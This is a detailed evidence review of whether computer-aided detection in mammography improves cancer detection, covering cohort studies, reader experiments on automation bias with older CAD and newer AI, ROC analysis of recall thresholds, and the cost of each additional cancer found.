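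MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports adjusted results that show the same contrast. The odds ratio for specificity was 0.87, which would lower a specificity of 91.9% to about 91%. The 2011 study is not fully independent of the first, since it used the same network and included the same years. If the original seven facilities were among the 25, then either recalls rose much less at the other 18, or the rise at the seven shrank after 2002.

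Radiologists' raw detection rate fell from 3.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to 3.2 after it, according to *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011). Invasive cancers fell from 2.8 to 2.3 per 1,000, while DCIS rose from 0.8 to 0.9, a change that could be chance. Taken at face value, the drop in invasive cancers would mean that CAD had led radiologists to overlook some of them.

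After adjustment for patient characteristics, hormone therapy, registry and year, the odds ratio for cancer detection was 1.01, so nearly the whole fall seems to come from differences in who was screened and when. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.06 overall, 0.96 for invasive cancer and 1.55 for DCIS, and none of these differed significantly from 1.

Fenton told Yee that the new study was partly meant to examine the stage and size of the cancers, which the earlier study had not done. Tommy Cupples, who had found smaller cancers with CAD in South Carolina, had made that omission a main criticism of the earlier study in 2007. The new, larger study did not repeat his result. The average invasive tumour measured 18.6 mm before CAD and 19.4 mm after it. The share of invasive cancers at stage I went from 60% to 58%, and the share that had not reached the lymph nodes went from 73% to 74%.

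### Older women on Medicare

The third study produced the best evidence in CAD's favour. According to Cancer.fr's *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*, it covered 409,459 mammograms taken between 2001 and 2006 from 163,099 women aged 67 to 89. Fenton and colleagues used a database that links Medicare billing records to regional cancer registries. Medicare paid for CAD separately, so the bills showed which mammograms had been read with it.

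CAD was associated with 17% more diagnoses of DCIS and 6% more diagnoses of early-stage invasive cancer, according to The ASCO Post. Invasive cancer was about equally common with and without CAD, but was more often found at an early stage with CAD. A useful screening aid should produce this pattern. If CAD had merely added harmless tumours, the total number of invasive cancers would have risen along with the early-stage share.

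Among women without cancer, additional imaging was 19% more common after screening with CAD, and biopsies were also more common. The study's billing records do not include the radiologist's BI-RADS assessment, so they show which tests followed a mammogram but not whether the radiologist recommended recall.

The change in stage has other possible explanations. CAD use among these women grew quickly during the study, so most mammograms without CAD came from the early years and most with it came from the later ones. Any other improvement during that time could look like an effect of CAD unless the researchers' adjustments fully accounted for it. Women whose clinics bought new equipment early may also have received better care in other ways. In the 2011 study, which covered much of the same period, the adjusted odds ratio for finding an invasive cancer at stage I rather than later was 0.97. The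 two studies grouped stages differently and included women of different ages, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The value of detecting the extra DCIS is more doubtful at these ages, because a slow-growing lesion has less time to become dangerous. Fenton and colleagues wrote in a later analysis, quoted by The ASCO Post, that many DCIS lesions may be overdiagnosed, "particularly in an older population". A woman whose DCIS would never have harmed her gains nothing from the diagnosis but may still have surgery.

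### Digital mammograms and the two recall rates

Lehman and colleagues' 2015 study came closest to the mammography that most American women were then receiving. It covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of the mammograms. Cancer was found in 3,159 women within a year of screening and before the next screen.

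| | With CAD | Without CAD | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% | 0.96 (0.89–1.04) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.10 | 0.99 (0.84–1.15) |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.91 | 3.05 | 0.92 (0.77–1.08) |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 1.39 (1.03–1.87) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.14 (0.87–1.50) |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.81 (0.60–1.10) |
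| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 1.02 (0.94–1.11) |

The only clear difference was in DCIS. The confidence interval for total cancers found excludes the 20% gain that Freer and Ulissey reported, but not a gain of 10%, so a smaller benefit from CAD remains possible.

Recall was slightly lower with CAD in this table, but higher with CAD in the raw counts. Radiologists recalled women after 10.3% of mammograms read with CAD (51,087 of 495,818) and 9.0% of those read without it (11,701 of 129,807).

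Both pairs of figures are correct, but they measure different things. A raw rate gives every mammogram the same weight, so the radiologists who read the most have the most influence on it. Lehman and colleagues' model estimated the rate for a radiologist in the middle of the range. The odds ratio also adjusts for the woman's age, race or ethnicity, and time since her last mammogram, as well as the year and the registry.

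An invented example shows how the two can differ. One radiologist recalls 8% of women and another recalls 12%, and CAD changes neither rate. Without CAD, the first reads 3,000 mammograms and the second reads 1,000, for 360 recalls in 4,000, or 9.0%. With CAD, the first reads 1,700 and the second reads 2,300, for 412 recalls in 4,000, or 10.3%. The raw recall rate is higher with CAD only because the radiologist who recalls more women read a larger share of the mammograms with CAD.

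Something like this probably happened in the study. Women screened without CAD were about twice as likely to be having their first mammogram (5.2% against 2.5%), and radiologists recall many more women at a first screening, when they have no older images for comparison. This difference should have lowered the raw recall rate with CAD, so it can't explain why that rate was higher. The remaining possible explanations are differences between the radiologists, the registries, or the women in other respects.

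Comparing the same radiologists' readings with and without CAD supports the adjusted result. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms each way, and their odds of correctly reading a healthy woman's mammogram as negative were almost the same with CAD as without it (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.05). CAD did not appear to raise recalls in this digital-era study, although it did in the film-era ones. Better software, more experienced radiologists or the design of the studies could explain the difference, but the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

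The study's most worrying result came from the same 107 radiologists, whose sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). However, they read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those mammograms as in the whole study, there were about 230 cancers, and the radiologists missed about 24 of them. They would have missed about 39 at the sensitivity measured with CAD. A difference of some 15 cancers is weak evidence that CAD does harm, and Lehman and colleagues advised caution because the result came from a subgroup.

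Half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so their few unaided readings may have been unusual. Some of the 107 worked at one site with CAD and another without it, and the two sites may have served different populations of women. Still, both this result and the overall sensitivity suggest that CAD gave no benefit.

The researchers also looked for a benefit from CAD in groups of women defined by age, breast density, menopausal status and time since the last mammogram, but found no consistent advantage. In women with extremely dense breasts, specificity was 91.4% with CAD and 89.5% without, but sensitivity was no better. With almost 40 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two significant results.

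### Objections to the evidence

Manufacturers and many breast radiologists disputed these studies, especially the first. Their objections had some merit in 2007, but the later studies answered several of them.

The CAD software in these studies was old, and the American College of Radiology argued in a statement, ACR (2007), that newer versions might perform better. Michael Linver made the same point about the 2011 study in Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, describing a "huge difference" between the technology of 1998 to 2006 and the technology current when he spoke. Others blamed film, because scanning it can add noise to the image before CAD analyses it. Lehman and colleagues' study removed the scanning step and extended the evidence to 2009, but CAD still did not improve detection. The study does not cover software released after 2009.

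Radiologists also needed time to learn how to use CAD, so Fenton and colleagues repeated their 2007 analysis without each facility's first three months of CAD use. The odds ratio for specificity went from 0.68 to 0.62, which is slightly worse, and they found no sign that the effects faded with time. Ferris Hall of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston nevertheless wrote in the accompanying editorial that "one possible flaw" was "the failure to assess the time it takes to adjust", as quoted by Diagnostic Imaging. Lehman and colleagues later excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, and their results did not change.

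The 2007 and 2011 studies recorded CAD use by facility, not by mammogram. In the 2007 study, six of the seven facilities said they used CAD on every screening mammogram, and the seventh said it used CAD on 80%. The 2011 study assumed that facilities with CAD always used it. If radiologists read some of those mammograms without CAD, the studies would underestimate both any benefit and the increase in recalls. The Medicare study identified CAD use from the bill for each mammogram and still found more testing with CAD and no more invasive cancer overall.

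The strongest objection to the 2007 study is that it included too few cancers. Only 7% of its mammograms had been read with CAD. Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned the ImageChecker's manufacturer, told Ridley that "virtually none" of the conclusions were statistically significant. His claim was true of the results for detection and sensitivity, but not of those for recalls, biopsies or specificity. Lehman and colleagues had 2,520 women with cancer in their CAD group and 639 in the group read without it. Their detection results are far more precise than those from 2007, although the smaller group still limits that precision.

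Critics also pointed out that facilities with and without CAD differed. Women at the 36 facilities without CAD were older and had denser breasts, and fewer of them had been screened recently, so they were more likely to have cancer. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist in Rochester, New York, added that the radiologists using CAD were less experienced. Diagnostic Imaging's report on the objections of Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, instead described the radiologists using CAD as more experienced and more likely to use double reading. The study's surveys support Destounis, since radiologists with under ten years' experience read 27% of the mammograms with CAD and 17% of those at facilities that never used it. Double reading was also less common at the CAD facilities.

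These differences matter much less when comparing the seven facilities before and after CAD. The women's average age was 55.1 before and 55.4 after, and the mix of experience among the radiologists changed little. Something else, such as recall policy, could also have changed when CAD arrived, but it would have had to produce a 31% rise in recalls across the seven facilities.

Lehman and colleagues faced a similar problem, as Asian and Pacific Islander women accounted for 34% of the mammograms read without CAD but 7% of those read with it. They adjusted for race and ethnicity, and accounted for differences in skill by comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD. They could not rule out that clinics had used CAD more often on difficult mammograms.

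Nishikawa had a better case against the 2007 study's finding on overall accuracy. Fenton and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, and Nishikawa said the curve "looks incorrect to me". Yulei Jiang, also of the University of Chicago, argued in Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD helps spot smaller cancers but may not change detection rate* that BI-RADS categories are unsuitable for an ROC curve. A 0 on that scale means more images are needed, so it has no definite place in a ranking of the categories by level of suspicion.

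The rates at the seven facilities partly support this objection. After CAD was introduced, specificity fell by 3.0 percentage points, but sensitivity rose by 3.6. Under a standard ROC model that assumes bell-shaped distributions of suspicion, both pairs of rates lie on almost the same curve, with an AUC of about 0.94 before and 0.93 after. This suggests that radiologists became more willing to recall women without getting much better or worse at telling who had cancer. The published fall in AUC therefore depends heavily on the finer BI-RADS categories, the adjustments and the comparison with the other 36 facilities, although the increase in recalls does not depend on the curve.

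Researchers on both sides of the argument had financial interests. Nishikawa owned shares in R2 Technology and received royalties from it. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the 2007 study, also held equity in R2 and advised the company, and MDedge reports that a co-author of the 2011 study held stock options in Hologic. The unfavourable results are therefore hard to attribute to researchers who stood to gain from CAD's failure.

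### Whether a flat detection rate can hide a benefit

In defence of CAD, Nishikawa argued that the detection rate must return to its old level even if CAD works, because a cancer found this year is no longer there to find next year. AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) gives an example that assumes 100 new cancers a year. Without CAD, radiologists miss 20 of them and find those 20 at the next screening. CAD halves the number missed.

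| | Missed last year | New this year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 20 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 20 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The number of cancers detected rises by 10% for one year and then returns to 100. The benefit continues, because each year radiologists find ten cancers one year earlier than they would have without CAD. In Nishikawa's *Measuring the Clinical Impact of CAD on Screening Mammography*, a fuller model that included tumour growth and interval cancers also gave a rise of only 10% when CAD halved the number of missed cancers, and the cancers found with CAD were smaller. Nishikawa noted that ordinary year-to-year variation in the number of cancers could hide a rise of that size.

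The reasoning is sound, and it weakens any argument that relies on the detection rate alone. In the example, a facility that had used CAD for 18 months would find on average 7% more cancers over that period, and one that had used it for 27.5 months would find 4% more. The 2007 study could not have detected either increase. Lehman and colleagues' equal rates of 4.1 per 1,000 also fit this reasoning for facilities that have used CAD for some years.

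A useless program would also produce a flat rate, but interval cancers can help distinguish it from a useful one. In Nishikawa's example, every missed cancer goes undetected until the next screening, but in practice some cause symptoms first. If a quarter of them did, 5 of the 20 missed cancers would surface between screenings each year before CAD. With half as many misses, 2 or 3 would, and that reduction would last.

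The 2007 results weakly suggest such an improvement. After the seven facilities adopted CAD, cancers found within a year of a negative mammogram fell from about 1.0 to 0.8 per 1,000, a trend Smith cited in CAD's defence. Chance could easily explain the drop, since there were only 25 such cancers in the CAD period, about 7 fewer than the old rate would have produced.

Lehman and colleagues recorded 375 interval cancers after mammograms read with CAD and 81 after mammograms read without it, and the adjusted rate was slightly higher with CAD. This is evidence against a large benefit, though the study could have missed a small one. In the trial described earlier, only 26% of interval cancers had been visible and missed. If CAD prevented half of those, interval cancers would fall by 13%, which is at the edge of the confidence interval in the Lehman study.

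Sensitivity did not improve significantly in any of the three Consortium studies. Levman judged that the 2007 and 2011 studies substantially understated CAD's benefit, because sensitivity does not account for cancers found one screening late. Levman suggested that this bias might explain why facilities without CAD had higher sensitivity than those with it in the 2011 study. The bias can't explain this by itself, since measured sensitivity still rises with CAD in Levman's own example. Some other difference between the facilities, or chance, must also have lowered the measured sensitivity with CAD relative to that without it.

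Nishikawa prefers to judge CAD by whether it finds cancers when they are smaller and at an earlier stage. The 2011 study reported both size and stage and found no improvement in either. After adjustment, the odds that an invasive tumour measured 15 mm or less were slightly lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.92), though not significantly. The Medicare study, however, found a shift to earlier stages. Lehman and colleagues did not report stage or size. The extra DCIS could also reflect earlier detection, but only in cases that would otherwise have become invasive.

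Deaths from breast cancer would be the decisive measure. Hall's editorial called for larger controlled studies that recorded them, but predicted that such studies would be "controversial, indeterminate, or quickly passé". Donald Berry, a biostatistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center who wrote the editorial on the 2011 study, thought that even a very large randomised trial could hardly detect an effect on deaths. According to Health Imaging's summary of his argument, few of the additional cancers would spread in the short time between detection with CAD and detection without it. This explains why nobody could prove that CAD saved lives, and suggests that any such benefit would be small.

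In the table below, the 2007 and 2011 rows give raw rates before and after CAD, the 2013 row gives adjusted differences, and the 2015 row gives modelled rates without and with CAD. A dash means the outcome was not among the study's main results.

| Study | Recall | Biopsy | DCIS found | Invasive cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | 10.1% to 13.2% | 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 | 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000, not significant | 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000, not significant |
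| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | 8.4% to 8.9% | – | 0.8 to 0.9 per 1,000, not significant | 2.8 to 2.3 per 1,000; total cancers unchanged after adjustment |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2013 | 19% more additional imaging | More biopsies | 17% more | No clear change overall, but more at an early stage |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | 9.1% and 8.7%, not significant | – | 0.95 and 1.19 per 1,000, significant | 3.05 and 2.91 per 1,000, not significant |

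## Why marks on cancers did not lead to more cancers found

CAD marked 77% of the missed cancers in the study behind its approval, yet in the largest digital-era study radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without it. Radiologists may have rejected correct marks along with the false ones, or given CAD little attention. They may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that a spot was harmless. CAD may also have worked best on calcifications, which radiologists seldom overlook. Researchers who know which patients have cancer can test these explanations by having radiologists read the same mammograms with and without CAD.

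### Correct marks that radiologists rejected

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) tested CAD on cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. This University of Chicago experiment is apparently the source of the 70% dismissal rate given earlier. Eight radiologists read 300 film examinations, 66 of them from women with such a cancer, and on average ignored 71% of the correct marks. More than one in five women in the study had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in screening, so the marks deserved far more attention than they would in a clinic.

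Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, found that radiologists responded even less to the marks. They used cases from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial, a large US trial that had not used CAD. Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with iCAD's SecondLook, and 15 read a different 300 with a later version of the ImageChecker. Half the cases in each set had cancer. The average AUC in this sequential-reading study rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with each system, which was not statistically significant. Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, reported that the radiologists left their cancer rating unchanged in about 98% of cases.

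Based on the published rates, the average radiologist acted on at most about one in twelve of iCAD's correct marks on cancers they had missed. Before seeing the marks, the average radiologist found 49% of the 150 cancers and missed about 76. The software marked 75% of the cancers, which left about 38 unmarked. Even if the radiologist had missed all 38 of those, the other 38 or so missed cancers must have had a correct mark. After seeing the marks, the radiologist found 51% of the cancers, or about three more.

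Unchanged decisions don't show whether radiologists examined the marked spots and rejected them or barely looked at them. The timing studies suggest that they looked, since reading took longer with each additional mark. Eight readers also improved significantly with CAD (four of the 14 using iCAD and four of the 15 using ImageChecker), which is more than chance would usually produce. These eight were not the less experienced readers, whom CAD's supporters might have expected to improve.

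Varying the size of marks might help radiologists decide which ones to take seriously. Among women whose cancer appeared as a mass and was correctly marked, Gilbert and colleagues found that readers recalled 94% when the mark was large and 71% when it was small. Among healthy women with mass marks, they recalled 10% when the mark was large and 5% when it was small. But the software drew larger marks on spots it scored as more suspicious. Those spots probably looked worse to the readers too, so the size of the mark may not have affected their decisions.

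These readers had also learned to dismiss marks. Their two months of training included practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get them used to rejecting marks when few cases are cancer. Radiologists need that skill to use CAD without recalling most of the women screened, but it may also make them more likely to reject a correct mark.

The best evidence that the way CAD marks are displayed matters comes from a Dutch experiment in which marks stayed hidden until the radiologist queried a spot on the image. Radiologists detected malignant masses more accurately this way than with ordinary marks, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* (2012). CAD thus produced useful information about masses that radiologists did not get from the usual display. The gain must have come mainly from cancers that radiologists had noticed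 but would have misjudged.

### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

A team at City University in London found the strongest early sign that CAD could make radiologists worse while studying a different question. The team wanted to estimate how often a reader makes a mistake when the software does, using data from two British experiments. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) had found no significant effect of CAD in those experiments, reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*. The first experiment, with 50 readers and 180 cases, included only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, so the City University team assembled a new test set.

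*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a test with 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD had correctly marked only ten of the cancers. It had put marks in the wrong place for 12 others and had not marked the remaining eight at all. Twenty readers who knew CAD from the earlier trial read the cases with its output, without knowing that it would miss so many cancers. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer.

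The cases might simply have been difficult, so the researchers had 19 other readers judge them without CAD. Those readers recalled 68%. A panel of experienced readers thought six cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, but the gap remained after the researchers excluded those cancers.

| Cancers, excluding the six probably invisible ones | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
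| All 24 | 61% | 73% |
| No mark on the mammogram | 33% | 54% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 55% | 67% |

This evidence has serious weaknesses. Four of the six invisible cancers had no mark, so the large difference in the second row rests on four cancers, however many people read them. The two groups also contained different readers. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first result, so they could not assign readers at random.

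In 2006, Stephen Taplin and colleagues avoided comparing different readers by having the same 19 community radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart. The mammograms came from 114 women who developed cancer within a year, 113 who developed it in the following year and 114 who remained free of cancer. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that sensitivity for the cancers diagnosed within a year was 63.2% without CAD and 62.0% with it. Specificity rose slightly with CAD.

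Average sensitivity was nearly the same with and without CAD, but the effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked cancers. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 82.7% to 83.1% for cancers with a correct mark but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for visible cancers without one. Taplin said the result showed that "it is hard to ignore the technology".

With CAD, the radiologists in Taplin's experiment found about a fifth fewer of the cancers that CAD did not mark. A loss of that size could cancel much of CAD's benefit in a clinic. In Morton and colleagues' sequential study, CAD added eight cancers but failed to mark up to 27 of those that radiologists found on their own. If radiologists in ordinary practice missed a fifth of those unmarked cancers, they would lose about five, compared with the eight gained.

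Alberdi and colleagues suggested that a missing mark could mislead readers in two ways. A reader may search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly, or may find something doubtful and decide that it is benign because CAD has not marked it. When they re-examined the earlier trial, they found signs that missing marks had reassured readers about healthy women. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman when reading without CAD tended to move closer to the correct decision when using it. Such reassurance can spare a healthy woman a recall, but it could also cause a reader to dismiss a cancer.

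Radiologists have some reason to rely on a missing mark. In the data of Gilbert and colleagues, CAD correctly marked 94% of the cancers that radiologists had found at that screening, so at most 6% of those mammograms had no marks. Among healthy women, 36% had none. An unmarked mammogram was therefore at least six times as common among healthy women as among women with a detectable cancer. A radiologist could learn this from experience and avoid some unnecessary recalls. Relying on a missing mark is most dangerous for the subtle cancers that the software also misses, and the radiologist can't tell which cases those are.

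Readers also did not readily notice when CAD became less reliable. Ten of the 20 readers in the first City University study answered questions about it afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed about the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although it had missed many more. Five thought its marks were more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

### Wrong suggestions from newer AI

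Experiments with deep-learning systems have found similar effects. In Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), *Automation bias in action*, ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases with false AI marks, their specificity rose rather than fell, from 21% to 39%.

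Both changes mean fewer recalls. Every reader did the unaided round first, so greater caution on the second reading could explain some of the fall in sensitivity. Eye tracking modestly supports the view that the AI reduced searching, because the readers' eyes paused slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed (0.44 pauses a second instead of 0.47). The readers evidently did look at the marks, since the median reading took 25 seconds when there were none and 34 seconds when there were four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

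Another 2026 experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, tested AI advice on the BI-RADS category instead of marks. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Six radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. CAD's approved procedure depends on radiologists reading first, but this offered little protection because they still switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases when they saw the advice after deciding.

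The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of the cases where they saw the advice first, and the most experienced did so in 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists, so this is weak evidence that experience made a difference. The overall rate fell to 17.8% when heatmaps showed which areas had influenced the AI, but the heatmaps were added in the last of three rounds, so practice with the system may also have contributed.

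A larger 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues found a clearer difference by experience. Its 27 radiologists believed they were testing a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

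Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans, false AI findings led inexperienced readers to rate 23% of scans as clear instead of 63%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear with or without the false findings. The British mammogram readers also resisted false marks, but their sensitivity fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, despite their long experience. The British study had no inexperienced group, so it can't show whether novices would have done worse.

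Readers do not always trust software more than people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined how second readers responded to a first opinion from either AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a human. The second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct findings, so distrust that helps readers catch the AI's errors can also lead them to reject what it gets right.

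All these studies used far more cancers or errors than a clinic would see. They show that wrong advice can sway even experienced readers, but not how often it does in screening. Pesapane and colleagues argue that such biases may have contributed to the failure of CAD, which researchers usually attribute to the limits of the software.

### Calcifications and masses

CAD works best on calcifications, which radiologists need the least help finding. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014), seven breast radiologists found 93% of malignant calcifications and 74% of malignant masses without CAD, and 95% and 73% with it. Neither change was significant, and the test included only 15 cancers of each kind. *CAD May Not be Necessary for Microcalcifications in the Digital era* (Destounis, Arieno and Morgan, 2012) also suggests that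 radiologists reading digital mammograms may need CAD only for masses.

CAD also missed most of the masses and other dense areas visible on mammograms taken before interval cancers were diagnosed. Ciatto and colleagues reviewed the earlier mammograms of 31 women with these cancers and saw 43 abnormalities, 41 of which were masses or other dense areas. CAD marked only 16 of those 41, but it marked both of the others, which were clusters of calcifications. More than half of the women had had only one view taken of each breast, so CAD had fewer images to analyze.

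Radiologists do miss some calcifications, however, and CAD marked most of those among the missed cancers that Birdwell and colleagues studied. If radiologists had acted on such marks, total detection should have risen. CAD's strength with calcifications can therefore help explain why the cohorts found more DCIS without finding more invasive cancer, but it doesn't explain why total detection did not rise.

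If the total number of cancers found stays flat while DCIS rises, radiologists must be finding fewer invasive cancers. One possible reason, which Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh gave Yee in 2011, is that radiologists had become complacent about subtle masses, even though they knew that CAD marked these less reliably than calcifications. The cohort results fit that idea, since radiologists found slightly fewer invasive cancers with CAD, but the adjusted differences were small enough to be chance.

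### Better discrimination or a lower threshold for recall

At least one experiment found that CAD increased detection. In Ciatto and colleagues' study, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1% with CAD, and 17 of the 19 radiologists improved, but recalls among healthy women also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. The radiologists might have become better at recognising cancer, or only more willing to recall women whether or not they had cancer.

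On an ROC plot, a radiologist who lowers the threshold for recall moves up and to the right along the same curve, while one who gets better at recognising cancer moves to a higher curve.

Each experiment gives one point without CAD and one with it. The standard model for checking whether both points lie on the same curve assumes that suspicion follows a bell-shaped distribution among women with cancer and another, equally wide, among women without it. Each rate can then be converted to a distance from the midpoint of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Without CAD, the sensitivity of 32.2% is 0.46 below the midpoint and the recall rate of 16.9% is 0.96 below it. The difference of 0.50 measures how well the radiologists separated the two groups. With CAD, the distances are 0.20 and 0.71, and the difference is 0.51.

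The radiologists' ability to recognise cancer had therefore hardly changed. The same curve predicts that if they had recalled 23.9% of healthy women without CAD, they would have found about 42% of the cancers, as they did with CAD. For the 11 cancers that had been clearly visible, the curve predicts 60%, and they found 62.6%. CAD may have helped a little with these, but the difference is only five or six of 209 readings.

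The counting method also favoured this pattern because it allowed CAD only to add recalls. Many of the added recalls looked close to random. With CAD, the radiologists recalled 30.7% of the 20 women whose cancers had shown minimal signs, not much more than the 23.9% of healthy women they recalled.

The same calculation works for the other experiments that give both rates. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of women without cancer whom the readers recalled.

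| Experiment | Sensitivity, without and with CAD | False-alarm rate, without and with CAD | AUC from the model, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciatto and colleagues | 32%, 42% | 17%, 24% | 0.64, 0.64 |
| Cole and colleagues, iCAD | 49%, 51% | 11%, 13% | 0.80, 0.79 |
| Cole and colleagues, ImageChecker | 51%, 53% | 13%, 14% | 0.79, 0.79 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second experiment | 78%, 81% | 14%, 13% | 0.90, 0.92 |
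| Alberdi and colleagues | 68%, 52% | 14%, 10% | 0.86, 0.83 |

These AUCs are useful only for comparing readings within an experiment. In the study by Cole and colleagues, the model gives an AUC of about 0.80, while the radiologists' detailed ratings gave 0.71. A single pair of rates doesn't determine the whole curve, and averaging over readers with different thresholds adds more error.

Only Taylor and colleagues' second experiment showed both a rise in sensitivity and a fall in false alarms, as better discrimination would produce, and neither change was statistically significant. Nishikawa and colleagues had readers record their confidence in each suspicious spot, which allows a better test of discrimination. Sensitivity rose by 9.9% and recalls by 12.1%, while a measure similar to the AUC that also requires the reader to find the right spot rose from 0.641 to 0.659 (p = 0.06). Most of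 the extra detection probably came from a lower threshold for recall, with perhaps a small gain in discrimination.

The calculation also affects how to interpret Alberdi and colleagues' result. Their readers without CAD found more cancers but also recalled more healthy women, 14% compared with 10% for the readers with CAD. If they had recalled only 10%, the model predicts a sensitivity of about 60% instead of 68%. Different thresholds could therefore explain about half of the 16-point gap in sensitivity. The other half suggests that CAD's errors misled the readers who used it, or that the two groups differed in skill.

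Radiologists find more cancers when they lower their threshold for recall, and a programme might reasonably want that. But they can lower it without buying software or checking its marks.

### What the experiments can tell apart

Taplin's radiologists found fewer of the cancers that CAD left unmarked, which suggests that the missing marks reassured them. If they had ignored the software, its marks would have made no difference. Cole and colleagues found that readers rarely changed their minds, but this does not contradict Taplin's result, because Cole's readers had already searched each mammogram and committed to a rating before CAD could reassure them.

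It is much harder to tell why radiologists rejected correct marks. They may have stopped trusting the marks after seeing so many false ones, or the cancers themselves may have looked benign. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to show radiologists the same marked cancers among different numbers of false marks. Neither Nishikawa and colleagues nor Cole and colleagues did this.

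The first British trial showed no net effect from CAD, but according to AuntMinnieEurope, a reanalysis found that CAD helped in some cases and harmed in others, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

The cohort studies can't show how much each explanation mattered because they did not record which cancers CAD had marked. In the study by Lehman and colleagues, the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it. Reassurance from missing marks could explain this, but so could differences between the women they screened. A clinic could investigate by saving the radiologist's first decision, the CAD marks and the final decision for every mammogram, then checking all three against a cancer registry. To see whether CAD had also weakened the first search, it would need some mammograms that radiologists read without expecting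 marks.

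## What each additional cancer cost

Clinics ran CAD on every mammogram, but it could help only the few women whose cancers the radiologist would otherwise have missed. The cost of finding one more cancer therefore includes the CAD fees for hundreds or thousands of mammograms on which CAD changed nothing, as well as the tests and treatment that followed when radiologists recalled more women.

### The account for 1,000 screens

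Cost per additional cancer = (F + T + R + B + D) ÷ C

Each term is the difference between 1,000 screens read with CAD and 1,000 read without it:

- F is the fees for CAD. At Medicare's 2003 rate they come to $19,130, and at the 2015 rate to about $7,000.
- T is the cost of the radiologist's extra time, about 6.4 hours at 23 seconds per mammogram.
- R is the number of added recalls multiplied by the average cost of the extra imaging.
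- B is the number of added biopsies multiplied by the cost of each.
- D is the number of added DCIS diagnoses multiplied by the cost of treatment.
- C is the number of additional cancers found.

An insurer should leave out T, because the professional part of the fee already pays for the radiologist's time. In 2003 that part was $3.31 per mammogram, or about $520 an hour at 23 seconds per check. A hospital with salaried radiologists would count their time and the equipment as costs, and the fee as income. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, also calculated a cost per cancer detected, but compared CAD with a second radiologist.

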